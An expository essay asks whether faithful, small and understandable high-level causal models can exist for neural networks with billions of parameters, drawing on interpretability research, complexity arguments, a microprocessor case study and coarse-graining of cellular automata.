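# Can Faithful High-Level Causal Models Exist for Systems with Billions of Parameters?

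## What is a high-level causal model of a neural network?

A high-level causal model of a neural network is a proposed description of how the network gets from its input to its output, made up of a short list of variables and a rule for how each depends on the others. An introductory example from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. In one high-level model of it, the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. The network itself contains unlabeled arrays of numbers, so proposing this model means claiming that some part of those arrays serves as the sum of the first two. In the language models behind current chatbots, the arrays are enormous, and researchers disagree about whether any short description of them could be true.

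### Parameters and activations

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic involving two kinds of numbers. Training adjusts the *parameters*, or weights, which then stay fixed. The network computes *activations* as it processes an input, and these generally differ from input to input. A *layer* is one stage of the chain, which uses its own parameters to combine the previous stage's activations and produce new ones.

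Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns the larger. Its middle layer has three activations:

Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Here ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). For the inputs 5 and 3, the middle-layer values are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The parameters are the nine coefficients, six in the middle layer (each 1 or −1) and three in the output (each ½). They are the same for all inputs, while the middle-layer values depend on the inputs.

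A language model works the same way at a much larger size. It splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer then updates these lists in two steps, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out (leaving aside some rescaling) as

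h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions in the text, so the list for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step transforms the list at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing list. After the last layer, one more table of parameters converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. This whole computation is one *forward pass*. To write a paragraph, the model runs a forward pass, appends a token, and repeats.

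Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network's parameters to a program's compiled binary and its activations to the contents of the program's memory while it runs. On this view, each parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones.

### The network as a causal model

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes, except for a few whose values come from outside the model. A forward pass already has this form, and the graph of its computations is also its causal graph. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with seven billion parameters in these terms. The input text supplies the outside values, the activations and outputs are the remaining variables, and the layer computations are the functions.

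An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever its causes would have made it, and lets the rest of the system run as usual. In the toy network with inputs 5 and 3, setting Y₁ to 6 instead of 2 changes the output to ½(6 + 0 + 8) = 7. The inputs stay the same, but the function for Y₁ now returns 6 regardless of x₁ and x₂. A causal model differs from a summary of correlations because it predicts what happens in every such case, including cases that never arise when the system runs undisturbed.

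In most fields, researchers have to discover the causal structure of the system they study. McGrath and colleagues describe neural networks as almost the opposite case, because researchers know the causal model with certainty, down to the individual parameter, can read all the variables at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) compares this with studying the brain. A neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of neurons, and loses access to them when the probe comes out or the animal dies. Even a complete map of the brain's connections would leave out how strong each one is. A researcher studying an artificial network can record every neuron on millions of inputs, set any of them at will, and return to the same neuron a year later. Meteorologists have even less control than neuroscientists, since they can't set the air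 pressure over the Atlantic to a chosen value and observe the effect.

The *low-level model* is the network itself, written as a structural causal model over its activations. We can read it directly from the network, so it is not a hypothesis. The open question is whether a far smaller model is also true of the same system.

### What a count of parameters measures

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that a look inside these systems shows "vast matrices of billions of numbers", which hold the parameters. In the causal model of a trained network, the parameters are constants inside the functions, as ½ is in Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃), rather than variables. The variables are the activations, which affect one another during a forward pass.

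A network's parameter count is not even a rough estimate of its number of causal variables, and it can be far too high or too low. Take one MLP step in a model of about seven billion parameters, with lists of 4,096 numbers and a middle stage four times as wide, which are typical sizes. The step contains 2 × 4,096 × 16,384 weights, about 134 million. For each token, it computes 16,384 + 4,096 = 20,480 activations, which are the causal variables. The step uses the same weights for every token, so only the number of activations grows with the text. Past about 6,600 tokens, this step has more activations than parameters.

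The parameter count also does not measure how intricately a network's variables depend on one another. For example, a layer that maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 new ones can use a table of 16.8 million weights. If every weight equals 1, each output is the sum of all the inputs, and that sum alone captures everything the layer passes on. If the weights are random, a single variable is no longer enough, although the number of weights is the same. The difference lies in the pattern of the weights, which can be found only by examining the weights or the effects of interventions.

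The billions of parameters still matter because they determine the network's functions, and an arbitrary function with billions of free constants could be very complicated. Whether the parameters count as constants or variables also depends on the question. They are constants when the question is how a trained network produces its output, but a researcher studying what training does to a network would treat them as variables, because training changes them.

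### Coarse-graining

Most everyday causal claims are about variables that each summarize a huge number of smaller ones. The air in a living room contains about 10²⁷ molecules, each with a position and a velocity. Its temperature is a single number that depends on their average energy, and a vast number of different arrangements of molecules share the same temperature. A *coarse-graining* is a many-to-one map like this, from detailed states or variables to fewer, coarser ones.

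In a room with a thermostat, the coarse variable, temperature, has a causal role. When the temperature drops below 20 degrees, the heater comes on, and while the heater runs, the temperature rises. This description is a *high-level model*, which is a causal model with far fewer variables than the system it describes. We can test it by opening a window until the room is at 15 degrees and checking that the heater comes on. The heater would also have come on if someone had cooled the room with blocks of ice, although the molecules would have ended up in a quite different arrangement. The model works because the heater's response depends on the temperature and hardly at all on which arrangement of molecules produced it.

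The thermostat model is accurate, to within perhaps half a degree, for interventions that warm or cool the room fairly evenly, but not for those that heat one corner. For example, if someone holds a lit match under the sensor, the heater stays off even in a freezing room.

In a neural network, coarse-graining maps activations to high-level variables. Geiger and colleagues show that any mapping of the kind they study combines three operations: leaving some variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. In the toy network, Y₁ + Y₂ always equals the gap between the two inputs, so one variable for the gap can replace the pair. The natural groupings are harder to see in a language model. Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A high-level variable may also correspond to a weighted combination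 of thousands of activations. Any proposed high-level model therefore needs an *alignment map*, a function that specifies which part of the network's activations realises which high-level variable. Without this map, researchers cannot test the model by intervening inside the network.

### Faithful, small, understandable

People who ask for a high-level model usually want it to be true of the network, much smaller than the network, and understandable. They often treat these three requirements as one.

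A high-level model is *faithful* when the effects it predicts for interventions match the network's, within a stated tolerance and over stated inputs and interventions. The thermostat example shows why the definition needs these qualifications. Matching the network's outputs on ordinary inputs is a weaker requirement, as the toy network shows. Geiger and colleagues end their series of simplifications with a model that has one yes-or-no variable in the middle, which records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The model outputs x₁ if yes and x₂ if no. They offer this as an exact simplification, and it does give the right answer for every pair of inputs. But if we run the network on 5 and 3 and overwrite Y₁ and Y₂ with 0 and 2, the values they take on the inputs 1 and 3, the yes-or-no variable flips to "no" and the model predicts an output of 3. The network still returns ½(0 + 2 + 8) = 5.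 It adds half the gap between the inputs to half their sum instead of selecting the larger input. The two methods agree on ordinary inputs but can differ under intervention. A model with the variables "gap" and "sum" gets this case right, along with every other setting of the middle layer, because Y₁ and Y₂ affect the output only through their total.

Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, however, because every network is a perfectly faithful model of itself, with zero error on every input and intervention. That model does not help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the strange paradox of the field that researchers have complete knowledge of these systems at the lowest level and still do not understand them.

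Requiring a smaller model is meant to exclude this trivial answer, but limiting the number of variables is not enough. A model could have just two variables, the input text and the output probabilities, joined by a function that is the entire network. It would make no errors, but the function would contain all the network's detail. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) addresses this by counting both the wiring and the contents of the components toward a description's complexity. The paper also notes that calling a component "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. A useful high-level model needs both few variables and short rules connecting them.

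Even a compact, faithful causal model may mean nothing to a human reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. A network might likewise compute with quantities for which people have no concept, and an exactly correct causal model over those quantities could be compact but opaque. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that the algorithms of networks that generalise are human-understandable, which they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. They think research into how networks work internally cannot succeed without it. They may be right, but the conjecture is as much about readers as about networks. If it is false, small faithful causal models might still exist, but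 people would be unable to understand them.

### Existence and discovery

A faithful model can also exist without anyone being able to find it. To test a high-level model, researchers must first guess which activations realise its variables. A list of 4,096 activations has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ subsets, a number with more than 1,200 digits, and weighted combinations and multiple layers add further possibilities. According to the Stanford AI Lab's introduction, researchers who test the wrong alignments might miss causal structure that is present. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no faithful model exists, unless the search had a good chance of finding one.

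Olah's comparison of neural networks with compiled programs is useful but limited. A compiled operating system is also very large, and reverse engineers often manage to understand such programs eventually. But they know before they start that a shorter, more readable version exists or once existed, because programmers wrote the source code with named variables. A trained network was not written by programmers. Training adjusted its parameters until its outputs were good, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the network implements a tidy program. So it is an open question whether a small faithful model of a network exists, and whether we could find it if it did. Counting the candidate alignments may be enough to show that a blind search is hopeless. Showing that no small faithful model exists would require a result about the functions the parameters define.

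## Does a network's complexity rule out a high-level causal explanation?

One common reason for doubting that small faithful models exist is that large networks seem too complex to have them. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, set out this reasoning in an essay for AI Frontiers. They are criticising *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain what a network does by finding the causal mechanisms inside it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

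1. Large networks are complex systems, with "countless weak nonlinear connections" between huge numbers of components.
2. Complex systems don't easily reduce to simple mechanisms. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.
3. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes.
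4. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system.

Hendrycks and Hiscott hedge several of these steps ("might", "seems unlikely") and don't offer them as a proof. They also object that short explanations leave out rare cases, which concerns how much of a network one model can cover, and that years of research have produced little. They conclude that the field deserves less money. Readers could easily draw a stronger conclusion from the argument, that no small causal model could be true of such a network.

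### Are the connections countless and weak?

Researchers can check how many parts a behaviour depends on by removing parts and measuring what changes. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for small groups of neurons (activations in the middle of each MLP) that work together on many different texts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model favour words that start with a vowel after "an". When these neurons are removed, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial".

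Those six layers contain 86,016 such neurons. The researchers measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Setting the six neurons to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99 on texts ending in "an", while setting six random neurons to zero did almost nothing. When the researchers kept the six, plus four neurons that matter for a wide range of texts, and zeroed all the others in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053. Removing any one of the six had little effect, so each connection is weak in a sense, but there are few of them.

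Work on subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") has also found small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control agreement on a standard test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that 18 neurons and one attention head carry nearly all the agreement information within the part of the network studied. The smallest circuits come from networks that researchers built to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training held most parameters at zero, and a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 connections could close a quoted string almost perfectly. Because ordinary networks are not trained this way, that result is weak evidence about them.

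Explaining everything a network does is harder. Shilov and colleagues could explain at least one layer's contribution in this way on 10.3 percent of new texts, and contributions from twelve or more layers on 3.3 percent. They note that the remaining texts may involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups that their search missed.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to account for nearly all of a small language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. On average, only 205 pieces mattered for any given token. But when the researchers removed the rest, which had little effect individually, the model's predictions fell to the quality it had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training.

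Hendrycks and Hiscott seem to be right about a network's full performance, which draws on a great many small contributions, but they are wrong about at least some individual behaviours.

### Mechanisms at more than one level

The comparison with weather and psychology supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to. Meteorologists ignore molecules because they have a better causal model, with pressure, temperature and humidity as coarse variables and laws that connect them. The example shows that molecules are the wrong place to start, but also that a system of countless interacting parts can have a good high-level account.

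Hendrycks and Hiscott agree. They criticise explanations that build upwards from neurons and circuits, and recommend studying networks from the top down. They favour *representation engineering*, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them to change how the model behaves. For example, researchers might find a pattern that corresponds to honesty and use it to make a model more honest. In the terms of the previous section, the pattern is a proposed high-level variable, the method for reading it from the activations is an alignment map, and strengthening it is an intervention. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite evidence that networks often keep their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. If so, the behaviour is insensitive to a lot of low-level detail, as a high-level model requires.

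Some philosophers think Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism rests partly on a misunderstanding. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that biologists study mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and that none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. A single activity at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. They respond to Hendrycks and Hiscott by name, saying that interpretability researchers can therefore reject the charge.

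This is a good reply to the idea that "mechanistic" means "neuron by neuron". It doesn't help a researcher who wants a complete account in terms of neurons, and it doesn't address the size of the explanation. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. That is compatible with the definition of faithfulness used here, because several high-level models can be faithful to one network, just as a thermostat has both a thermal and an electrical description. Whether each model predicts the effects of interventions is still a matter of fact.

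Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare networks to people, who often can't say why they chose one parking spot over the next. But the causes of a driver's choice may have a simple description even if the driver can't report them. Interpretability researchers can also intervene on a network's activations, so they don't have to rely on its self-reports.

### A terabyte and a kilobyte

The comparison of sizes seems to be the most persuasive part of the argument, and there is a precise version of it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Write K(f) for the complexity of the network's function and K(g) for that of the explanation. Rao proves that if

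K(g) < K(f) − c

for a fixed constant c, then the explanation and the network give different outputs on at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. If the two agreed on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would have been that simple all along.

The theorem is correct, but its implications for high-level models are limited. The disagreement may occur on only one input among trillions, and a model can still be faithful within a stated tolerance despite that. The size of the weight file is also only an upper limit on K(f), since a one-line program can generate a table of identical weights, however large the table is. Nobody knows how far below a terabyte the shortest program for an advanced model is, and no general method can calculate it.

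The theorem also concerns an explanation that must reproduce the network's full output, whereas high-level models usually predict something coarser. Suppose a computer adds two numbers of a thousand digits each. Predicting the whole answer requires all two thousand digits, but the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A model with two ten-valued variables predicts it exactly, however long the numbers are. In Rao's terms, "the last digit of the sum" is a different function from "the sum", with a much lower complexity. Whether a language model writes "is" or "are" may be similarly simple, even if its full list of next-token probabilities isn't.

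A kilobyte is also a strange limit. Hendrycks and Hiscott choose it because they think an explanation should ideally fit in short-term memory, but people understand plenty of longer things by learning them in parts and writing them down. A long book is about a megabyte of text, or a millionth of a terabyte. How much readers can take in also depends on what they already know. Gauderis and colleagues account for this by including a subjective measure of how hard an explanation's components are to interpret when they calculate its length. A sentence that mentions a Fourier transform may therefore count as much longer for someone who doesn't know the term than for an engineer.

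### Explaining one behaviour and replacing the whole network

The last step of the argument is that if a network has a short explanation, a small network could replace it. This holds if the explanation can do everything the network does, because engineers could then run the explanation instead. But a faithful model of one behaviour can replace the network only for that behaviour.

A network can be impossible to compress much as a whole and still have a short, faithful explanation for each thing it does. Suppose a network has a billion separate behaviours, each with a faithful one-kilobyte model, about the length of a paragraph. Together the models would fill a terabyte, and if they had nothing in common, the network couldn't be compressed to much less than that. Real networks surely don't divide up this neatly, and a billion paragraphs would be too many for anyone to read.

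A short explanation can also describe how a system works without listing everything it stores. A printed telephone directory is hard to compress because the numbers follow no pattern, but one sentence can explain that a reader finds a name in alphabetical order and reads the number beside it. This explanation correctly predicts that looking up a different name will give the number beside that name, though we need the directory to know what that number is. Similarly, a network that stores millions of facts might have a simple method for retrieving them, even though the facts themselves could never fit in a paragraph.

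Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss a real case in which a short explanation led to a replacement. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons that detects curves. The group spans the first five layers and involves about 50,000 parameters. The researchers explained in two sentences that early edge filters combine into rough lines, which build lines and early curves, which then combine into curves. One of them used this understanding to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, without training. Its responses to the same images closely matched those of the original.

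Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. The curve detector suggests a gap in this reasoning, because training can find a procedure that no programmer had written down, and people may be able to describe that procedure once they can inspect it. Hinton may still be right about pedestrians, which are much harder to define than curves.

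Kästner and Crook also reply to the worry that models such as GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, are too complex to explain. They argue that researchers don't have to examine the parameters one at a time, because the goal is to find patterns, and the same pattern can involve many parameters and recur in many places. Often a fairly abstract description is enough. This is a reasonable account of how an explanation could be short, but the evidence for it in their paper comes mostly from the early layers of one image network, and edges and curves may be unusually easy to describe.

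Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considers the worry that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are useless. Potts answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists persist with systems that are much less convenient to study. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't establish how fast explanations grow with the size of the network, which the sceptic's claim depends on.

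### What the stronger conclusion would need

To show that no small faithful model exists for a given behaviour, tolerance and set of interventions, someone would have to prove that every causal model below a certain length, under every allowed alignment map, predicts the wrong effects more often than the tolerance allows. The claim has to name a behaviour because a small faithful model of any one behaviour would refute the claim that none exist.

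Results of this kind exist for random functions. Rao considers a function whose yes-or-no answer to each input is decided by a coin toss. Almost certainly, any description much shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states this for descriptions nearly as long as the table, but the counting in the proof supports it only up to about 18 percent of the table's length, which is enough here. If trained networks were like random functions, the sceptic would be right.

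A network's answers to different inputs can't all be arbitrary, because its weights are too small to store that many unrelated answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion different three-token inputs. Recording a random yes-or-no answer to each would take 125 trillion bits, but a terabyte of weights holds only 8 trillion, and real inputs can be whole pages of text. In this sense, the network is already a drastic compression of its own behaviour. This doesn't prove that a much shorter description exists, since behaviour can be far more regular than a random table and still be too complicated to describe in a paragraph.

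*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the sceptic a more promising argument. It describes an extreme case in which training gives a system a separate internal part for every regularity in its data. Such a system would perform well without forming any coarser model of the world, and there would be no small set of variables to find. A sceptic could also try to show that networks are computationally irreducible, meaning that running them is the fastest way to predict them, but that alone would not show that they lack coarse laws. Both claims are about how a network computes, so they need evidence from inside the network.

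### A microprocessor with a known hierarchy

Failed searches can be mistaken for evidence of this kind, as Jonas and Kording (2017) show in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used the standard tools of neuroscience to study the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely and that was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Using a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, they recorded the chip's activity as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

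Computer science students learn the high-level model of such a chip. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit adds numbers using adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the tools would lead them towards this description.

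They first disabled transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest affected some games and not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that a particular game happens to need, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

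The other methods also found real but unhelpful patterns, which together did not give the textbook's account of the chip. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen but did not directly set it. Averaged activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were a by-product of the computation. Granger causality, a statistical method that checks whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future, correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For Pitfall, however, it missed the influence in the opposite direction. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing.

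The chip had a faithful high-level model, because its designers had built it to follow one, but the tools Jonas and Kording used failed to find it. They remark that testing the right structure would be fairly easy if someone had a way to propose it. Their study therefore weakens any inference from a failed search to the absence of a model. It doesn't show that neural networks have such models, since no designer built them to follow one. The experiments were also narrow. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game.

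The same distinction applies to the disappointing results that Hendrycks and Hiscott list. Some were failures of a tool. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. If a tool gives nearly the same result for a trained network and a partly scrambled one, that result isn't evidence about whether the trained network has a simple structure. Another of their examples is more serious, because researchers tested a specific proposal and found that it held only over a narrow range. Researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, uses for one task, and those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott are also concerned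 with where to spend research money, and for that purpose high-level models that exist but that nobody can find are of little use.

### Effective theories as a standard

Krakauer and colleagues offer a test for when a complex system has a good high-level description. An *effective theory* describes a system using a few coarse variables and predicts their future without referring to the lower level. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses quantities such as mass and pressure instead of the position and momentum of each molecule. The coarse variables *screen off* the details, which means that once we know the variables, knowing more about the molecules hardly improves the prediction.

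Krakauer and colleagues hold that any claim of emergence requires at least a coarse-graining that shortens the description of a system and still predicts what the system will do. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the emergent properties of complex systems, such as large networks, as a reason to doubt that these systems have simple explanations. On Krakauer and colleagues' stricter definition, emergence instead implies that a system has a compressed high-level description.

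Krakauer and colleagues don't think language models have clearly met the standard. Sudden jumps in test scores as models grow, which AI researchers often call emergence, are not enough. Researchers would have to identify the coarse variables inside the network and show that they explain or predict its behaviour while screening off the weights and activations. One example is OthelloGPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, which seems to form an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence incomplete because another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and because they saw only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose legal moves.

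They also explain why success in physics may not carry over. A gas consists of nearly identical molecules, so individual differences average out. The sum of a million independent contributions of similar size typically varies by only about a tenth of a percent, and adding more weak influences makes the coarse description more accurate. In a network, training adjusts every weight individually, using structured information from the data. The contributions are neither interchangeable nor independent, and even a tiny one may serve a function. Coarse variables could still screen off the details, as Krakauer and colleagues accept, but researchers have to demonstrate this for each network.

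Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, have since tried to build such a theory. They trained one small network to compress a language model's activations up to the current token into 128 numbers, and another to predict the next 128 numbers from the current ones. In every model and dataset they tested, the compressed states predicted their own future better than the raw activations or several standard summaries did. As a model worked through mathematics problems, the states fell into recognisable phases, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking a result. Pushing the model towards a chosen state changed its reasoning in the corresponding way.

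This is the sort of evidence that Krakauer and colleagues asked for, but it leaves much unresolved. A variable that changes slowly is easy to predict from its own past, whether or not it controls anything, so the steering experiments matter more than the prediction scores because they indicate that the states have effects. A faithful causal model would also have to predict the effects of each intervention, and keep doing so when activations with the same 128-number summary differ in their details. The theory has far fewer variables than the language model, but the rule that takes one state to the next is itself a trained network, so the theory doesn't yet have the short rules that would make it easy to understand.

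## Can a system that is unpredictable in detail follow simple laws at a coarser scale?

A system is *computationally irreducible* when no method of finding its later states is much quicker than running it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between, so the solar system is not irreducible in this sense. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that irreducible systems exist throughout nature, and that this is why scientists struggle to model complex systems. If large neural networks are irreducible too, it can seem that no small model could predict them.

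*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about future AI systems with general abilities. It compares them to ecosystems and brains, whose behavior depends on many nonlinear interactions with their surroundings. The essay quotes Beckage and colleagues, who write that no simplified model can predict the future state of an irreducible ecosystem. It concludes that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the exact environment of interest, and that data from inside the agent offers no shortcut.

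The essay claims only that advanced AI systems are plausibly irreducible. One of its main pieces of evidence is the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain. The essay attributes this failure to irreducibility, but the evidence is weak because the project may simply have suffered from poor management and inflated goals, as one commenter suggested. Even if networks are irreducible, there could still be a shortcut for predicting some summary of their state, and a high-level model only has to predict such a summary.

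The essay grants that coarse models can make robust predictions about irreducible systems, as the gas laws do for molecules, but holds that such predictions are limited in scope. A commenter responded with the example of AlphaZero, a chess-playing program. Nobody can tell which moves it will make without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The essay's author answered that a researcher would have to be extremely lucky to extract facts like this from a network quickly. They disagree much less about whether a coarse model could exist than about how much it could cover and how hard it would be to find.

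### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

A *cellular automaton* is a row or grid of cells that all update at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the elementary automata, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Some rules quickly produce a uniform or repeating pattern. Others produce patterns that look random, or structures that move and collide. Wolfram conjectured that most of these other rules are irreducible.

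Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to find a coarser automaton that would correctly describe each of the 256. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells and treat each block as one large cell. A block of three cells has 2³ = 8 possible states. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, and record what happens to the middle one. This loses no information.
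2. Choose a *projection*, which assigns each block state to one of a smaller number of coarse states. This step discards information.
3. Write a rule for the coarse states. To find out what three coarse states lead to, take three blocks that project to them, look up the result for the middle block, and project it.
4. Check that every choice of blocks in step 3 gives the same answer. If not, the attempt has failed, and the search continues with another N or another projection.

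If P is the projection, F the rule for blocks and G the coarse rule, the check is that

P(F(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = G(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for all blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃. In other words, running the detailed system and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the coarse system. If the two routes agree for one coarse step, they agree for any number of steps, so the coarse automaton never drifts away from the original.

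Rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random, but it passes the check. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one of the three is black and it is a neighbour. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three and made a coarse cell black only when its whole block was black. The resulting coarse automaton is rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. This is because three black cells in a row under rule 146 can only come from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row (three whole blocks) three steps earlier. Solid black stretches therefore shrink steadily from both ends, regardless of the irregular pattern around them.

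Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules of every degree of complexity. A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, describes their search. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every projection onto two states, of which there are 65,534 for four-cell blocks. For larger blocks, they started by merging two states and merged more only when the check required it. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-reversed versions. They suspect that a bigger search would succeed with these too.

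Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, ran a bigger search for cases where one elementary rule describes another, using blocks of up to seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to project a seven-cell block onto two states, too many to try one by one, so their algorithm rejects a projection as soon as part of it breaks the coarse-graining condition. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, and left open how to prove that no others exist.

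### An irreducible automaton with a predictable coarse level

Rule 146 can't settle the question, because nobody has proved that it is irreducible. Rule 110 can settle it. This rule is *computationally universal*, which means it can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore count it as irreducible, yet they found that it still has a predictable coarse level. Rule 110 never produces the pattern white-black-white-black-white, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. If a coarse cell is black when its five-cell block has this pattern and white otherwise, every coarse cell is white after one step and stays white.

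This refutes the claim that an irreducible system can't have a predictable coarse level, but we learn almost nothing about rule 110 from it. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. Their other coarse-grainings of rule 110 have the opposite problem of discarding too little. With blocks of six cells, they could reduce 64 states only to 63. With blocks of twelve, they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096 states, or 28 percent, but the resulting automaton was still as complex as the original.

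Israeli and Goldenfeld also give two less trivial examples. The first is Albert and Culik's universal automaton, which has 14 states. After filling some gaps in its rule table, they coarse-grained it to a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. The coarse states track three kinds of persistent structure in the original and ignore more complicated details. In the second example, each cell contains a letter and a digit, where the letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. The automaton as a whole is irreducible, but the digits obey a simple law. This example is artificial, since it is really two systems side by side, but it shows that some coarse variables of an irreducible system can be easy to predict.

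### What the projection discards

Some of the detail that a projection discards makes no lasting difference even to the original system. In rule 146, for example, some pairs of different six-cell blocks soon lead to the same pattern, so merging them discards nothing that affects the later pattern. Other discarded detail greatly affects the original system but not the coarse automaton. If we replace one three-cell block in rule 146 with another, and neither block is all black, the difference can spread without limit, yet the coarse automaton stays the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that a complex rule can become a simple one only by losing detail of this second kind.

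The coarse automaton can't be used to answer questions about that detail. When rule 146 starts from a random row, the solid black stretches soon die out. The coarse automaton is then white everywhere, while the original goes on producing its irregular pattern. The coarse description is still exact, but it is useless for studying that pattern.

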